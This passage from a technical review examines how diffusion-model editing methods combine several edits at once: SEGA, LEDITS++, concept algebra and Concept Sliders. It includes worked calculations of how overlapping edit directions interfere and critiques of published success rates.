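The "cannot tell" answers may explain the joint rate in the second set, if the team left those faces out of the rate for each attribute but counted them as failures in the joint rate. Makeup would then have succeeded on 41 of 42 faces, with three unclear, and the hat on 39 of 44, with one unclear. Together with the one failure to remove a smile, that makes 7 clear failures and 4 unclear labels, leaving 34 successes out of 45, which gives a joint rate of 75.6 percent. This works only if no face counted as a failure on two attributes, which is consistent with the team's report that every face in the second set had at least three of the four. The assumption about how the team counted is a guess,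 and it fits the first set less well.

If the guess is right, the edits clearly failed on 7 of the 45 faces instead of 11. The joint success rate would then be 84.4 percent, still below the expected 93 percent. The unclear cases may also be partial failures, since raters might be unsure about a hat because the model drew only part of one.

Even a real drop for the hat has several possible causes:

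- The 45 faces were unusual. To qualify for the second set, a face had to be a smiling man with no hat and no makeup, and hats may simply be harder to add to such faces.
- The edit from male to female may have changed the hair, which occupies the area where the hat has to go. The team makes this edit by pushing away from "male" and towards "female" at the same time, so the second set may have involved five directions.
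- The strengths and thresholds may have been less suitable for the combination than for the hat alone.

Adding only the hat to the same 45 faces, at the same settings, would have separated the first cause from the others. Adding the remaining edits one at a time would then have shown which of them lowered the rate. The study also provides little evidence about attribute bleed, because the published rates cover only the attributes the user asked for.

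Scenes with separate objects are easier for SEGA. Starting from "a crowded boulevard", the team reduced the people and the trees by different amounts. In the resulting grid of images, each could change while the other stayed much the same. People and trees mostly occupy different parts of the picture, so this is close to the case in which Bradley and colleagues proved that adding noise predictions works.

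### Comparison with other methods

The team also compared SEGA with three other methods on four kinds of task, choosing each method's settings on one group of random seeds and testing on another. On tasks with several edits, SEGA succeeded 80 percent of the time and each of the other methods 35 percent. One was the summing method of Liu and colleagues, which in the example images made larger changes than SEGA and produced artefacts with three or more concepts. Another was Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture through the network's cross-attention layers. It accepts only one edited prompt, so it tends to omit some of the changes when that prompt includes several.

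The third came from *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2023), which optimises a mixture of two text embeddings for each edit. It reports that small edits are harder to isolate when the attribute is correlated with other parts of the image. *SEGA*'s appendix says this method is about as good as SEGA at making several edits to faces, which seems inconsistent with their scores of 35 percent for this method and 80 percent for SEGA.

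SEGA's lead on multiple edits is large, but the sample was probably small. All four scores are multiples of five, which would fit 20 images per method, with 16 successes against 7. Summing without a mask did slightly better than SEGA on style changes (100 percent against 90) and on removing objects (35 against 30). Masking is less useful for style because the whole picture has to change. Where both methods succeeded, raters judged SEGA's image closer to the original in 83 percent of pairs and the unmasked sum's in 13 percent.

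It is harder to tell whether combining four edits damages the image. The Fréchet Inception Distance improved after editing, but the size of the edited set may explain part of the improvement. The score also covers all the edited faces together, so an improvement from single edits could hide damage from combinations of four.

### Several edits to a real photograph

SEGA edits pictures that the model generates. To edit a photograph, the program first needs noise from which the sampler would reproduce it. Tsaban and Passos (2023), in *LEDITS*, combined SEGA with an existing technique called edit-friendly DDPM inversion. The program makes a noisy copy of the photograph at every noise level. It then works out the fresh noise that would take the sampler from each copy to the next:

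zₜ = [xₜ₋₁ − m(xₜ)] / σₜ

Here m(xₜ) is the sampler's update before it adds fresh noise. Running the sampler again with the stored values of zₜ returns the original latent exactly. Adding SEGA's terms to the noise prediction then changes the picture. The user can also write a new main prompt to combine two kinds of edit in the same run. Tsaban and Passos show, only with example images, that the strength of an edit still rises smoothly with its setting. They leave measurement to later work.

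That work followed within months in *LEDITS++* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), which adapted the inversion to a faster sampler and cut the time for a style edit from about 10 seconds to 1.8. For combining several edits, the more important change is a second mask. Each edit phrase produces cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each location of the image responds to each word. The program combines these into one coarse 16 × 16 map and keeps the highest-scoring region. Within that region, it keeps only the values that also pass SEGA's threshold, which gives the edit a finer outline.

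Brack and colleagues checked the masks against hand-labelled objects in 4,983 photographs. The combined mask matched the objects better than either mask alone, and nearly as well as a network built to find objects from text. It should therefore keep edits to a tree and a car separate. It can do much less to separate edits to a smile and a moustache, because each cell of the attention map covers a 4 × 4 block of latent locations, and both edits belong in nearly the same cells.

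*LEDITS++* (2024) reports a test of three simultaneous edits on 100 CelebA photographs. Its conference supplement lists the five attributes as glasses, smile, hat, wavy hair and earrings, which gives ten possible sets of three. With ten random seeds per set, each method produced 10,000 images at each setting. Each image's CLIP score was the average for its three edits, and LPIPS measured its change from the original. The LEDITS++ method gave the best trade-off, with high CLIP scores and comparatively small changes.

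Edit-friendly DDPM inversion, a rival method, also reached an average CLIP score above 0.25, using a single prompt for all three changes and no masks. After looking through the images, Brack and colleagues took this level to mean that every edit had worked. So separate masked directions were not necessary for three edits to succeed, but they changed the rest of the photograph less.

The experiment doesn't show how much the edits interfered, because it has no results for one or two edits on the same photographs. An average of three CLIP scores can also hide a weak edit if the other two are strong. The comparison left out the original LEDITS, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the second mask. The thresholds ran from 0.7 to 0.9, so each mask kept 10 to 30 percent of its values before the program intersected the two. Depending on how much the two masks overlapped, the final edit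 could be much larger than SEGA's 1 to 5 percent.

Brack and colleagues also built a benchmark of 120 editing tasks, some of which ask for several changes. LEDITS++ succeeded on 87 percent of the tasks with the larger Stable Diffusion XL and 79 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers do not give a separate rate for tasks with several changes. They generated 72 candidates per task and picked the best by hand, so the rates measure how often at least one of the 72 was good. A user who generates one image should expect a lower success rate.

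The masks protect only what lies outside them. In one failure, Brack and colleagues got the standing cat they asked for, but its fur colour and tail shape had changed. They suggest describing the particular animal in more detail or letting the user draw the mask. When several edits target one face, the masks cover most of what the user wants to preserve, including the person's identity.

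## Concept algebra: replacing one concept's part of the prediction

Composable Diffusion and SEGA add new attributes to the prediction without removing existing ones. If the prompt describes a photograph and the user adds "Baroque painting", the prediction still pushes the image towards a photograph. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui et al., 2023) describes a method that removes the old style before adding the new one. It also gives a condition under which a concept has a separate component that can be removed.

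### Concepts as subspaces

In this method, a concept is a variable, such as sex or artistic style, and a prompt gives each of its possible values a probability. For example, "a man" makes one sex certain, while "a person" leaves both possible. Wang and colleagues represent each prompt by its score, which is the noise prediction up to scaling.

Suppose a prompt sets two concepts Z and W, say style and content, independently of each other, with probabilities Q_Z and Q_W. The score is *arithmetically composable* for this pair if it always splits into a sum,

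s(Q_Z, Q_W) = s_Z(Q_Z) + s_W(Q_W)

where the first term lies in a subspace R_Z and the second in a subspace R_W. A subspace contains everything one can build by scaling and adding a fixed set of directions. Changing the style then moves the score only within R_Z. (The equation holds after subtracting the score of some baseline, which has no effect on the final edit.)

Not every pair of concepts allows such a split. Wang and colleagues prove that it exists if the image is *causally separable* with respect to Z and W. This means that the image has three parts, x_Z, x_W and ξ, which an invertible and differentiable function g assembles into the full picture, and that

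p(x_Z, x_W, ξ | z, w) = p(x_Z | z) p(x_W | w) p(ξ)

In other words, an artist could prepare the style part knowing only the style and the content part knowing only the content, then combine them. The remaining part, ξ, is whatever neither concept affects. Brushstrokes could belong to one part and the outlines of objects to another, since the parts need not be regions of the picture.

The proof starts from the probability density of the image, which is the product of the three factors above and a fourth that accounts for how g stretches space. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the gradient of the logarithm is also a sum. One of its terms depends only on z, another only on w, and the rest are the same for every prompt, so subtracting the baseline removes them.

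Because the sampler works on noisy arrays, the condition has to hold at every noise level. Wang and colleagues assume this rather than derive it from the clean image. Noise can break the condition, just as it limits Bradley and colleagues' guarantee for projective composition.

### Removing one component and inserting another

The program cannot observe s_Z directly, but it can find the subspace R_Z by comparing prompts. Under causal separability, two prompts that differ in Z and agree in W have scores whose difference lies in R_Z. Wang and colleagues prove that these differences span the same subspace whatever the shared value of W. The user therefore writes a few *spanning prompts*, such as "a man" and "a woman" for sex. At each sampling step, the program does the following:

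1. It runs the network on the spanning prompts and subtracts the first prediction from each of the others.
2. It computes P_Z, the projection onto the subspace that these differences span. If there are many spanning prompts, it keeps only the strongest directions, enough to account for a chosen share of the variation.
3. It runs the network on the original prompt c and on a new prompt c′, and combines the two predictions:

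   ε_edit = (I − P_Z) ε(x, c) + P_Z ε(x, c′)

4. It applies classifier-free guidance with ε_edit in place of the ordinary prompted prediction, and takes a denoising step.

For example, c can be "a portrait of a mathematician" and c′ can be "a person". The first term keeps everything about the mathematician except the component for sex, and the second supplies that component from the neutral prompt.

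The subspace depends on the current x, so the program recomputes it at every step. Editing a person's sex takes five network runs per step (two spanning prompts, the original prompt, the new prompt and no prompt), compared with two for ordinary guidance. For style, Wang and colleagues used 28 styles, which takes about 30 runs per step.

They also offer a version that needs less computation, in which P_Z is a mask that selects the entries where the predictions for two prompts differ. Those entries come from the new prediction and all others from the old one. To draw a particular toy in front of the Eiffel Tower, they found the toy's location by comparing the predictions for "a toy" and "a soccer ball". They used the original network outside the mask and a second network inside it, which they had deliberately overtrained on the toy until the rest of a prompt had little effect on its output.

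Writing out the edit formula shows what else an edit can change. If causal separability holds exactly, the result is the original prediction, plus the intended change in Z, plus

P_Z [(content part of c′) − (content part of c)]

This last term is unwanted. It is zero if the two prompts have the same content or if R_Z and R_W are perpendicular, but causal separability does not guarantee either condition. It is therefore safer to repeat the content in the new prompt, as Wang and colleagues do in their style edit, where c′ is "a portrait of a mathematician, in Fauvism style".

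### How many concepts fit

Assuming causal separability, a concept with L possible values needs a subspace of at most L − 1 dimensions. The score of a prompt that leaves the value uncertain is a weighted average of the scores of prompts that specify it. The weights depend on x but sum to one, so subtracting a baseline leaves at most L − 1 independent differences. A concept with two values therefore needs one direction, which two spanning prompts are enough to find.

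Style has many more values, but Wang and colleagues show that its subspace can still be small if style is made of simpler concepts, such as colour and texture, that affect separate parts of the image. The dimension of the style subspace is then at most the sum of the simpler concepts' dimensions, even though the number of possible styles is the product of their numbers of values. Five such concepts with four values each would give 1,024 styles in at most 15 dimensions.

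These numbers are tiny compared with the 16,384 values in Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent, which has room for 16,384 perpendicular concepts with two values each, or about 600 with 28 values each. A shortage of dimensions is therefore very unlikely to explain why a few edits to a face interfere with each other.

The bound limits the size of each subspace but not the angle between two of them, so two concepts can overlap heavily even though thousands of other dimensions are free. Smiles and beards, for example, can overlap because both change the area around the mouth and the network has learned how they occur together in photographs. By contrast, two random directions in 16,384 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.01 and would hardly interact.

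### Tests with one concept at a time

Wang and colleagues first edited six two-valued concepts in Stable Diffusion: dog or cat, beach or forest, formal or casual clothes, boy or old man, smiling or gloomy, and sunny or rainy. The edits worked in the images they show, but they give no success rates for these pairs.

Other examples rely on the method's ability to set a concept to a chosen level. Averaging the predictions for "a female nurse" and "a male nurse" and inserting the sex component of the average produced androgynous nurses. The paper also compares the method with negative prompting, which subtracts the prediction for an unwanted concept. Subtracting "male" from "a portrait of a king" left the figures looking male, whereas inserting the component for "female" changed their sex.

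The only test with human raters covered style. Wang and colleagues combined seven styles, such as Baroque painting and Gothic stained glass, with seven subjects that rarely appear in those styles, such as a nuclear power plant and a jazz concert. They made images for each of the 49 combinations by writing the style into the prompt, by adding the style's noise prediction with Liu and colleagues' software, and by concept algebra. Ten raters ranked the results next to one reference image for the style and another for the content. The raters consistently preferred concept algebra, though the paper also shows exceptions.

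Replacement may not be the only cause of this result. The concept algebra runs used the unedited prompt for the first 20 percent of the steps so that the content could settle, much like SEGA's warm-up period. Wang and colleagues do not mention a similar delay for the summing method. Testing the summing method with the same delay would have separated the effect of projection from the effect of timing.

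### Why antlers break separability

Species and sex are the paper's example of two concepts that are not causally separable. An image plausibly has a species part, which includes fur or skin and a snout or a nose. But it has no sex part that stays the same across species, because the features that mark a male depend on the species. Male deer have antlers, for example, and men do not.

Wang and colleagues tested this by trying to turn a portrait of a nurse into one of a male nurse. The edit failed when they found the sex subspace from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", but worked when they found it from "a man" and "a woman". If sex and species were separable, both pairs should have given the same subspace.

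The comparison supports the theory, but the failure could have another cause. At every step, the network predicts the noise in a half-finished picture of a nurse as though the picture showed a buck. Such mismatches were rare in training, so the predictions may be poor whether or not the concepts are separable. Testing the deer subspace on other pictures of deer would have shown whether it captured the difference between male and female deer.

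The example also shows that separability depends on the range of values the user cares about. A concept that is not separable over the full range can become separable with a narrower choice of W. The sex edit worked for nurses because every prompt was about people. The same reasoning suggests finding an age direction from faces and not expecting it to work on buildings.

### Dishes and cuisines

Many pairs are less clear-cut than deer and people. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, studied cuisines and ingredients, which should be separable in principle but often appear together in photographs. They projected the predictions for many prompts onto a cuisine subspace and used the silhouette score to measure how well the prompts grouped by cuisine. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tight and far apart.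 They then adjusted the vectors for the mean and variance of each ingredient and measured again. A large rise in the score means ingredients had been affecting the cuisine subspace.

| Prompts | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| "Ingredient in region cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "Food in region cuisine made with ingredient" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Bread to Japanese cuisine, using strongly regional foods | −0.17 | 0.54 |
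| Cooking techniques, raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Rewording the prompt removed most of the ingredients' influence in the first case, so part of the apparent entanglement comes from how the user builds the subspace. In the last row, adjustment made no difference and the score stayed low. Cooking techniques also produced little change in the pictures, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that this subspace was not very expressive.

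They read a large rise as a sign of limited causal separability, but it may only mean that the concepts are separable and their subspaces are not perpendicular. They saw that changing the ingredient shifted the vectors in a similar way for every cuisine, as one would expect in that case. If the concepts were not separable, the shift would depend on the cuisine, as the marks of sex depend on the species. When combining edits, a program can correct for a uniform overlap if it knows the angle, but no single correction works for a shift that varies with the other concept.

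The images also contained stranger errors. Asking for boiled or poached food often changed the objects around the food but not the food itself, and asking for Asian cuisine tended to add chopsticks and small dishes of rice. When Zeng and colleagues changed the cuisine of bread to Japanese, they got sushi with a bread-like texture on top, and when they changed chicken to fast food, they got a chicken-shaped burger. They had used one spanning prompt per region, which may have reduced Japanese cuisine to the model's default image of sushi.

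### Two edits in succession

Wang and colleagues' formula changes one concept. The following extension to two is not from their paper. It applies the formula twice to the earlier sketch of overlapping age and smile directions, now with these axes:

- age has the axis (1, 0)
- smile has the axis (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two is 0.6

The value 0.6 is illustrative. As before, an attribute's level is the projection onto its axis. Both levels start at 0, and the user wants to raise both to 1.

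Setting age first gives (1, 0). The smile level is already 0.6 because the axes overlap, so the second edit adds only the remaining 0.4 along the smile axis. That moves the point by (0.24, 0.32) to (1.24, 0.32), where smile is 1 but age has risen to 1.24.

In the other order, the smile edit comes first and gives (0.6, 0.8). The age level is then 0.6, and raising it to 1 gives (1, 0.8). Age is now correct, but smile is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24. In either order, the attribute set first overshoots by 24 percent.

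| Method | Result | Age level | Smile level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace age, then smile | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Replace smile, then age | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1.24 |
| Add both directions | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Solve for both levels together | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

Replacement overshoots less than addition here because the second edit adjusts for the change already made by the first. For a cosine of k, replacement overshoots the first attribute by k(1 − k), which is at most 25 percent for positive k, while addition overshoots both attributes by k.

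Opposite targets are much harder to reach together. If the user sets age to 1 and then smile to −1, the second edit moves the smile level from 0.6 to −1 and pulls age down with it. The result is (0.04, −1.28), where the age level is only 0.04, so the second edit almost completely undoes the first. Adding the two edits would only weaken them, giving levels of 0.4 for age and −0.4 for smile.

For concepts with larger subspaces, let P₁ and P₂ be the projections, t₁ and t₂ the predictions that supply the new components, and s the starting prediction. Doing edit 1 first and edit 2 second gives a result that differs from the reverse order by

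P₁P₂(t₂ − s) − P₂P₁(t₁ − s)

The order makes no difference if the subspaces are perpendicular, because both products of projections are then zero. Otherwise, the order matters unless the two terms cancel. Causally separable concepts can still have overlapping axes, so separability does not rule out an order effect. Two mask edits give the same result in either order except where the masks overlap. There, the later edit completely overwrites the earlier one.

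Repeating the edits in turn reduces the error. With a cosine of 0.6, each further edit shrinks the remaining error to 60 percent, so a second round cuts the overshoot on age from 24 percent to under 9. Solving for both levels together removes the error in one step, and the order of the edits no longer matters. However, for targets of 1 and −1 the exact solution is (1, −2), which is twice as far from the start as the solution for 1 and 1, so it may carry more risk of quality collapse.

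The sketch leaves out the rest of the sampling run. In practice, the program would compute both subspaces from the same x, apply the edits, take a denoising step and then compute new subspaces from the result. Small order effects could build up over many steps or largely cancel. The result of combining trained sliders can also depend on their order, though for a different reason.

### Replacing compared with adding

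Replacement suits concepts that exclude each other. A picture has one overall style, so a Baroque component should replace the photographic one rather than be added to it. Repeating the same replacement within a step has no further effect, whereas adding a direction twice doubles it. However, replacement has no natural strength setting, because the new prompt fixes the level. Intermediate levels require a mixture, such as the averaged nurses. Addition gives the user a slider directly, but the same setting can be too weak for one picture and too strong for another.

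Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, combine parts of both approaches. They built a collection of 5,078 visual concepts, each with about 30 short descriptions, and average the embeddings of a concept's descriptions to get its vector. For each picture, a vision-language model picks the relevant concepts. The program then looks for weights that rebuild the picture's own vector v from theirs while keeping most of the weights small or zero:

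v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + r

where each d is a concept's vector and r is whatever the concepts cannot explain. To turn a cat into a dog, it replaces the cat's vector with the dog's and keeps the weight. Subtracting the old v from the new one leaves w_cat (d_dog − d_cat), so the edit is still an addition, but its strength depends on how much "cat" the program found in this picture.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with ordinary vector addition on PIE-Bench, a standard set of image-editing tasks. The difference was large with one editing system and small with another. With P2P-Zero, the LPIPS distance from the original picture fell from 0.274 to 0.120, while the CLIP score for the requested result rose slightly, from 23.16 to 23.84. With InfEdit, which already changed the pictures less, LPIPS fell from 0.137 to 0.126 when they edited text embeddings and to 0.110 when they edited noise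 predictions.

Replacement also requires a counterpart concept to replace. To add rust to a bicycle, Luo and colleagues use the vision-language model to generate one, such as "normal". For attributes like glasses or a hat, the counterpart is the absence of the attribute, which is harder to describe and may cover many different faces.

Fitting all the concepts together might avoid the order problem. A program could replace several vectors in the same decomposition, and the changes would add to the same total in any order. The new vectors could still overlap with each other or with concepts the user wanted to keep. Luo and colleagues do not measure this, since their comparison does not vary the number of concepts changed at once. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues also change one concept at a time, so none of the three papers shows how many concepts can be replaced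 in one image.

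## Concept Sliders: stacking up to fifty adapters

Summed guidance and concept algebra compare prompts while the image is forming, so each added concept needs more runs of the network at every step. Concept Sliders makes the comparison during training and stores the result in a small LoRA adapter. Adding another slider takes very little extra computation, and Gandikota and colleagues stacked up to fifty on one image, compared with four edits in SEGA's test. They concluded that the stack did not damage the images, but they took all their measurements with one slider at a time.

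### Training a slider from opposing prompts

An age slider starts from three prompts, "person", "old person" and "young person". The aim is a new distribution of pictures of people in which signs of old age are more probable and signs of youth less so:

p*(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) [p(c₊ | x) / p(c₋ | x)]^η

Here c is the concept to edit ("person"), c₊ and c₋ are the two opposites, and η sets the strength of the shift. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(x | c₊) / p(x | c₋), because p(x) cancels. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives a target for the noise prediction:

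ε*(x, c) = ε(x, c) + η [ε(x, c₊) − ε(x, c₋)]

The slider's target subtracts the prediction for the opposite attribute, instead of the unprompted prediction that Liu and colleagues' rule subtracts, so whatever old and young people have in common mostly cancels.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model, with the unfinished adapter attached, partly denoises an image of a person from pure noise.
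2. The frozen original model makes a noise prediction for each of the three prompts, and the program combines them into the target.
3. The program adjusts the adapter so that its own prediction for "person" moves closer to the target.

Training on text therefore needs no photographs. Ecosyste.ms' *Concept Sliders for Precise Control of Diffusion Models*, a copy of the official code's README, gives a rank of 4 and a guidance strength of 4 for an age slider. After training, the user's prompt describes only the picture, which avoids the problem of fitting the prompts behind all fifty sliders, together far longer than 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), within the text encoder's 77-token limit.

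### Holding race and gender fixed

The README warns that an age slider trained on a single pair of opposites makes old people male. To prevent this, Gandikota and colleagues add *preservation prompts*, which name the attributes that should stay the same. The target becomes

ε*(x, c) = ε(x, c) + η Σₚ [ε(x, (c₊, p)) − ε(x, (c₋, p))]

where p runs over a list such as the names of several races. One term compares "Asian old person" with "Asian young person". Both prompts specify the same race, so the difference between them should contain little change of race. The formula adds the terms instead of averaging them, so a longer list also strengthens the edit unless the user lowers η.

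Concept Sliders tested the age slider on 2,500 images, then removed each main component in turn. For comparison, it also ran Prompt-to-Prompt and the summing method of Liu et al., adding "old person" to "picture of person".

| Method | CLIP score change | LPIPS | Race or gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Without preservation prompts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 19% |
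| Summed prompts | 3.14 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 33% |

The preservation prompts account for most of the improvement. Without them, the slider changed race or gender about as often as summed prompts did, so storing the direction in an adapter does little by itself to prevent bleed. The full slider also had the largest CLIP score change, so a weaker edit alone does not explain its low rate of bleed. Gandikota and colleagues did not test summed prompts with the same preservation list, which would have been a fairer comparison.

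The low-rank limit also helped. An unrestricted weight change nearly doubled the bleed and had the largest LPIPS of the five. Gandikota and colleagues argue that the small adapter has room only for the attribute itself, and they point to backgrounds and clothing that the low-rank slider left unchanged.

Preservation prompts protect only the attributes they name. An age slider trained to preserve race and gender is not trained to keep smiles or hair unchanged. A stack of fifty sliders contains 1,225 pairs that could interfere. If every attribute had two values and each pair of prompts named one of them, each slider would need 98 pairs of prompts to protect the other 49 attributes. Gandikota and colleagues do not try this. They list the remaining interference among their limitations and call for an automated way to choose which attributes to preserve.

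### Sliders from pairs of images

Some attributes, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow, are hard to put into words. For these, a user supplies a few pairs of images, typically four to eight, that differ only in the attribute. Call the "before" image xᴬ and the "after" image xᴮ. The program adds noise ε to both and trains one adapter on the loss

‖ε₋(xᴬ, ∅) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(xᴮ, ∅) − ε‖²

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the noisy versions of the two images, and ε₋ and ε₊ are the model's predictions with the adapter at a negative and a positive scale. The adapter therefore has to help the model reconstruct small eyes at a negative scale and large eyes at a positive one. This objective doesn't train the adapter to change features that both images share, such as the person's hair colour.

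Gandikota and colleagues' eye-size slider increased eye area by 175 percent, close to the 184 percent increase in the training pairs. Two methods that learn a concept from example images without contrasting pairs increased it by 97 and 81 percent and changed the rest of the picture much more (LPIPS of 0.23 and 0.21, against 0.06 for the slider). Their samples also gained blonde hair and blue eyes, which were common among the large-eyed examples.

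The image-pair method can also copy controls from another kind of generator. In StyleGAN, an older face generator, individual neurons control features such as the cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. Gandikota and colleagues turned these neurons up and down and trained sliders on the resulting images. The fifty-slider demonstration mixes sliders from text, image pairs and StyleGAN.

### Switching the sliders on late

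During sampling, the program leaves the sliders off at first and switches them on once the layout has formed. Gandikota and colleagues varied when the sliders switched on over 2,500 images, at a fixed slider scale. Switching on earlier gave a stronger edit but changed more of the picture. The best compromise was about timestep 750 to 850 out of 1,000, after the first 15 to 25 percent of the noise schedule. Wang and colleagues used a similar delay of 20 percent for concept algebra. In *Text Slider*, Chiu, Fang and Chen (2025) chose timestep 800 for sliders that change the text encoder instead of the denoising network.

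The delay allows larger values of α before the picture loses its structure. Because the original model produces the layout before any sliders are turned on, a stable layout in a picture made with many sliders is weak evidence that they don't interfere with each other's details.

### The fifty-slider demonstration

*Concept Sliders* states in its introduction that "over 50 unique sliders can be composed without degrading output quality". The main evidence is a figure in which each row adds more sliders from left to right, up to fifty. Two more figures in the appendix start from an ordinary image and add ten sliders one by one. Gandikota and colleagues describe the fifty-slider result as qualitative, and their description of the figure gives the number as "up to 50", not "over 50".

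The later material adds no measurements of stacked sliders. The abstract of the 2024 ECCV conference version describes combining sliders as efficient but gives no number. On that version's project page, Gandikota and colleagues again say they show the effects of stacking up to fifty sliders "qualitatively". The code's README lists training scripts and notebooks for trying out sliders, but no benchmark for stacked sliders. The largest quantitative test in the appendix covers 15 sliders at 12 strengths each, but only one slider at a time.

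The figures show that an image can stay coherent with some set of fifty sliders at some strengths. A few examples can't show how often this happens, whether the first slider's attribute is still at its intended level after 49 more are added, or how many attributes changed without being requested.

The stack's effect depends heavily on the slider strengths, which the paper's text does not give. In the earlier sketch with straight directions, fifty perpendicular edits of length 1 would move the model's state about 7.1 times as far as one edit. If each slider were set to a seventh of its normal strength, the whole stack would move the state about as far as one slider at normal strength.

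Small overlaps also matter more in a large stack. Suppose every pair of directions in the sketch had a cosine of 0.1, which would be barely noticeable with two sliders. With fifty sliders at strength 1, each attribute would rise by 1 from its own slider and by another 4.9 from the other 49. If the overlaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of 0.7. A coherent picture made with fifty sliders would therefore be evidence about the overlaps only if the sliders were strong.

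A stack of sliders can change most people's race or gender while every picture still looks good. If each slider independently changed one or both in 10 percent of images, the measured rate of bleed, about 35 percent of people would keep both through ten sliders and about half a percent through fifty. An age slider probably causes more bleed than most, since a weather slider, for example, has little reason to change a face. But even at 1 percent per slider, only about 61 percent of people would keep both through fifty.

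Other features of a stack could make it look safer than it is:

- *Sliders with nothing to change.* Many of the published sliders are for vehicles, furniture or weather. A rust slider may do very little to a portrait, yet it counts towards the total.
- *Sliders that improve quality.* Raters saw distorted hands in 62 percent of 150 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion XL, but in only 22 percent of 150 images made with a "fix hands" slider. Including such a slider could hide damage from the others.
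- *Changes that look plausible.* In a two-slider example with "cooked" and "fine dining", the second slider also made the portions smaller. That suits fine dining, so a viewer may not notice that an unrequested attribute has changed.

The low-rank limit also weakens as the stack grows. Each adapter has rank 4, but the sum of fifty can have a rank of up to 200, so the stack as a whole no longer has the constraint that reduced bleed in the single-slider test. The effect on bleed is unknown, because that test compared one small adapter with an unrestricted change and included no stacks.

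### Independent tests of single sliders

Later measurements suggest that some of these sliders are quite weak at ordinary settings, and weak sliders are easier to stack in large numbers than strong ones. Chiu and colleagues tested the sliders on Stable Diffusion XL with 1,000 images per attribute and a single positive strength. The CLIP score rose by 2.01 for age, 0.90 for smile, 0.39 for "chubby" and 0.32 for curly hair. LPIPS was only about 0.02 for the last three, so the images barely changed. Their own slider for curly hair raised the CLIP score by 1.29 at the same LPIPS, which suggests the model could have produced more curl without changing the image more.

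For attributes that are harder to describe in words, a slider may change other properties more than its target. Chen, Wei and Yin (*Measured Sliders*, 2026) tested the official Concept Sliders method on lighting direction, defined as the brightness of the right half of the image minus that of the left. They divided each change by the attribute's natural range to make attributes comparable. On 553 prompts, lighting direction moved by 0.039 of its range, while the most affected of five other properties, such as brightness or saturation, moved by 0.085. Using the largest of the five side effects makes the slider look somewhat worse than using their average would. Still, the lighting followed the slider's setting consistently in only 33.5 percent of the tests.

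Chen and colleagues also measured how success falls as more of their own sliders operate together. They trained one adapter each for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint, with a penalty for changing the other four properties. They tried all ten pairs and all ten triples, with every combination of increases and decreases. All the requested properties moved in the right direction in 96.7 percent of the tests with pairs and 86.1 percent of those with triples.

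If each slider succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs, triples would succeed about 95 percent of the time. The extra failures suggest that a third slider makes the first two less reliable, even when the sliders were trained not to affect each other's properties. The test was also lenient, since any movement in the right direction counted as success. However, the tested properties are simple ones that describe the whole image, and faces may behave differently. Most of the tested properties also depend on the same pixel colours, so a combination such as more brightness and less contrast may be hard to achieve for reasons unrelated to adapters.

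Researchers could test Concept Sliders in a similar way. They would apply random sets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 sliders, each at a strength that visibly works alone, and compare images generated from the same prompts and starting noise. For each set size, they would count the requested and unrequested changes that appeared and ask people to rate the images for damage. CompSlider, which trains its sliders to work together, measures Concept Sliders in combination, but with far fewer than fifty.

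### Stacking in sequence and summing

In *CharGen*, Dihlmann, Killguss and Lensch (2025) built a portrait editor from Concept Sliders and found a failure that the fifty-slider figures do not show. They trained sliders for expression, facial structure, age and hair on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with settings from −10 to 10. For speed, they combined the sliders with StreamDiffusion, which denoises several images or steps in one batch.

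They tried two ways of applying several sliders. In LoRA stacking, the program loaded each adapter at run time and *fused* it, writing its change into the model's weights, before going on to the next. In LoRA merging, the program first summed the changes and then applied the total.

Dihlmann and colleagues found that sequential stacking progressively distorted the faces and removed detail, but merging did not. Their evidence is a row of example images for each method, showing the gradual removal of make-up. They attribute the problems with stacking to "weight accumulation".

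The order of loading alone cannot explain this difference, because adding two matrices to the original weights one after the other gives the same total as adding their sum. If the program fused each slider once, at the same strength as in the merged version, both versions should have had the same weights apart from rounding errors, and so produced nearly the same images.

A likelier explanation, though only an inference from the paper's description, is that the program fused new changes without removing the old ones. Suppose a user moves the make-up slider from 2 to 4 and then to 6. The weights should end up with 6BA added to them, but if the program fuses each new setting on top of the last, they end up with 12BA. Continuing in steps of 2 up to 10 would give 30BA. This would fit the example, in which one attribute changes step by step and the damage builds up. If this explanation is right,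 the model fails because one direction is much too strong, and the result is little evidence of how many different sliders the model can take.

The merged version may also have been weaker than a true sum. Dihlmann and colleagues say in one place that they average the sliders' weight matrices, but their formula adds them. Averaging 14 sliders would give each one a fourteenth of its set strength, which would protect the face but weaken every slider as the user added more. The merging function they name and their description of it both fit summing better.

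Attributes still interfered with each other after merging. Changing age also changed lip size, and combining age with make-up could make the image less sharp. Dihlmann and colleagues attribute this to training each slider without regard to the others. The change in lip size may be partly legitimate, since real lips get thinner with age, but a user who has already set the lip size will want it to stay the same.

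They ran the editor with up to 14 sliders, but measured only how long each edit took. An edit took 0.53 seconds with one slider, 0.85 with five, 1.30 with eight and 2.55 with 14. A fully merged network should run equally fast with any number of sliders, so the extra time probably comes from preparing the adapters or from applying each one separately.

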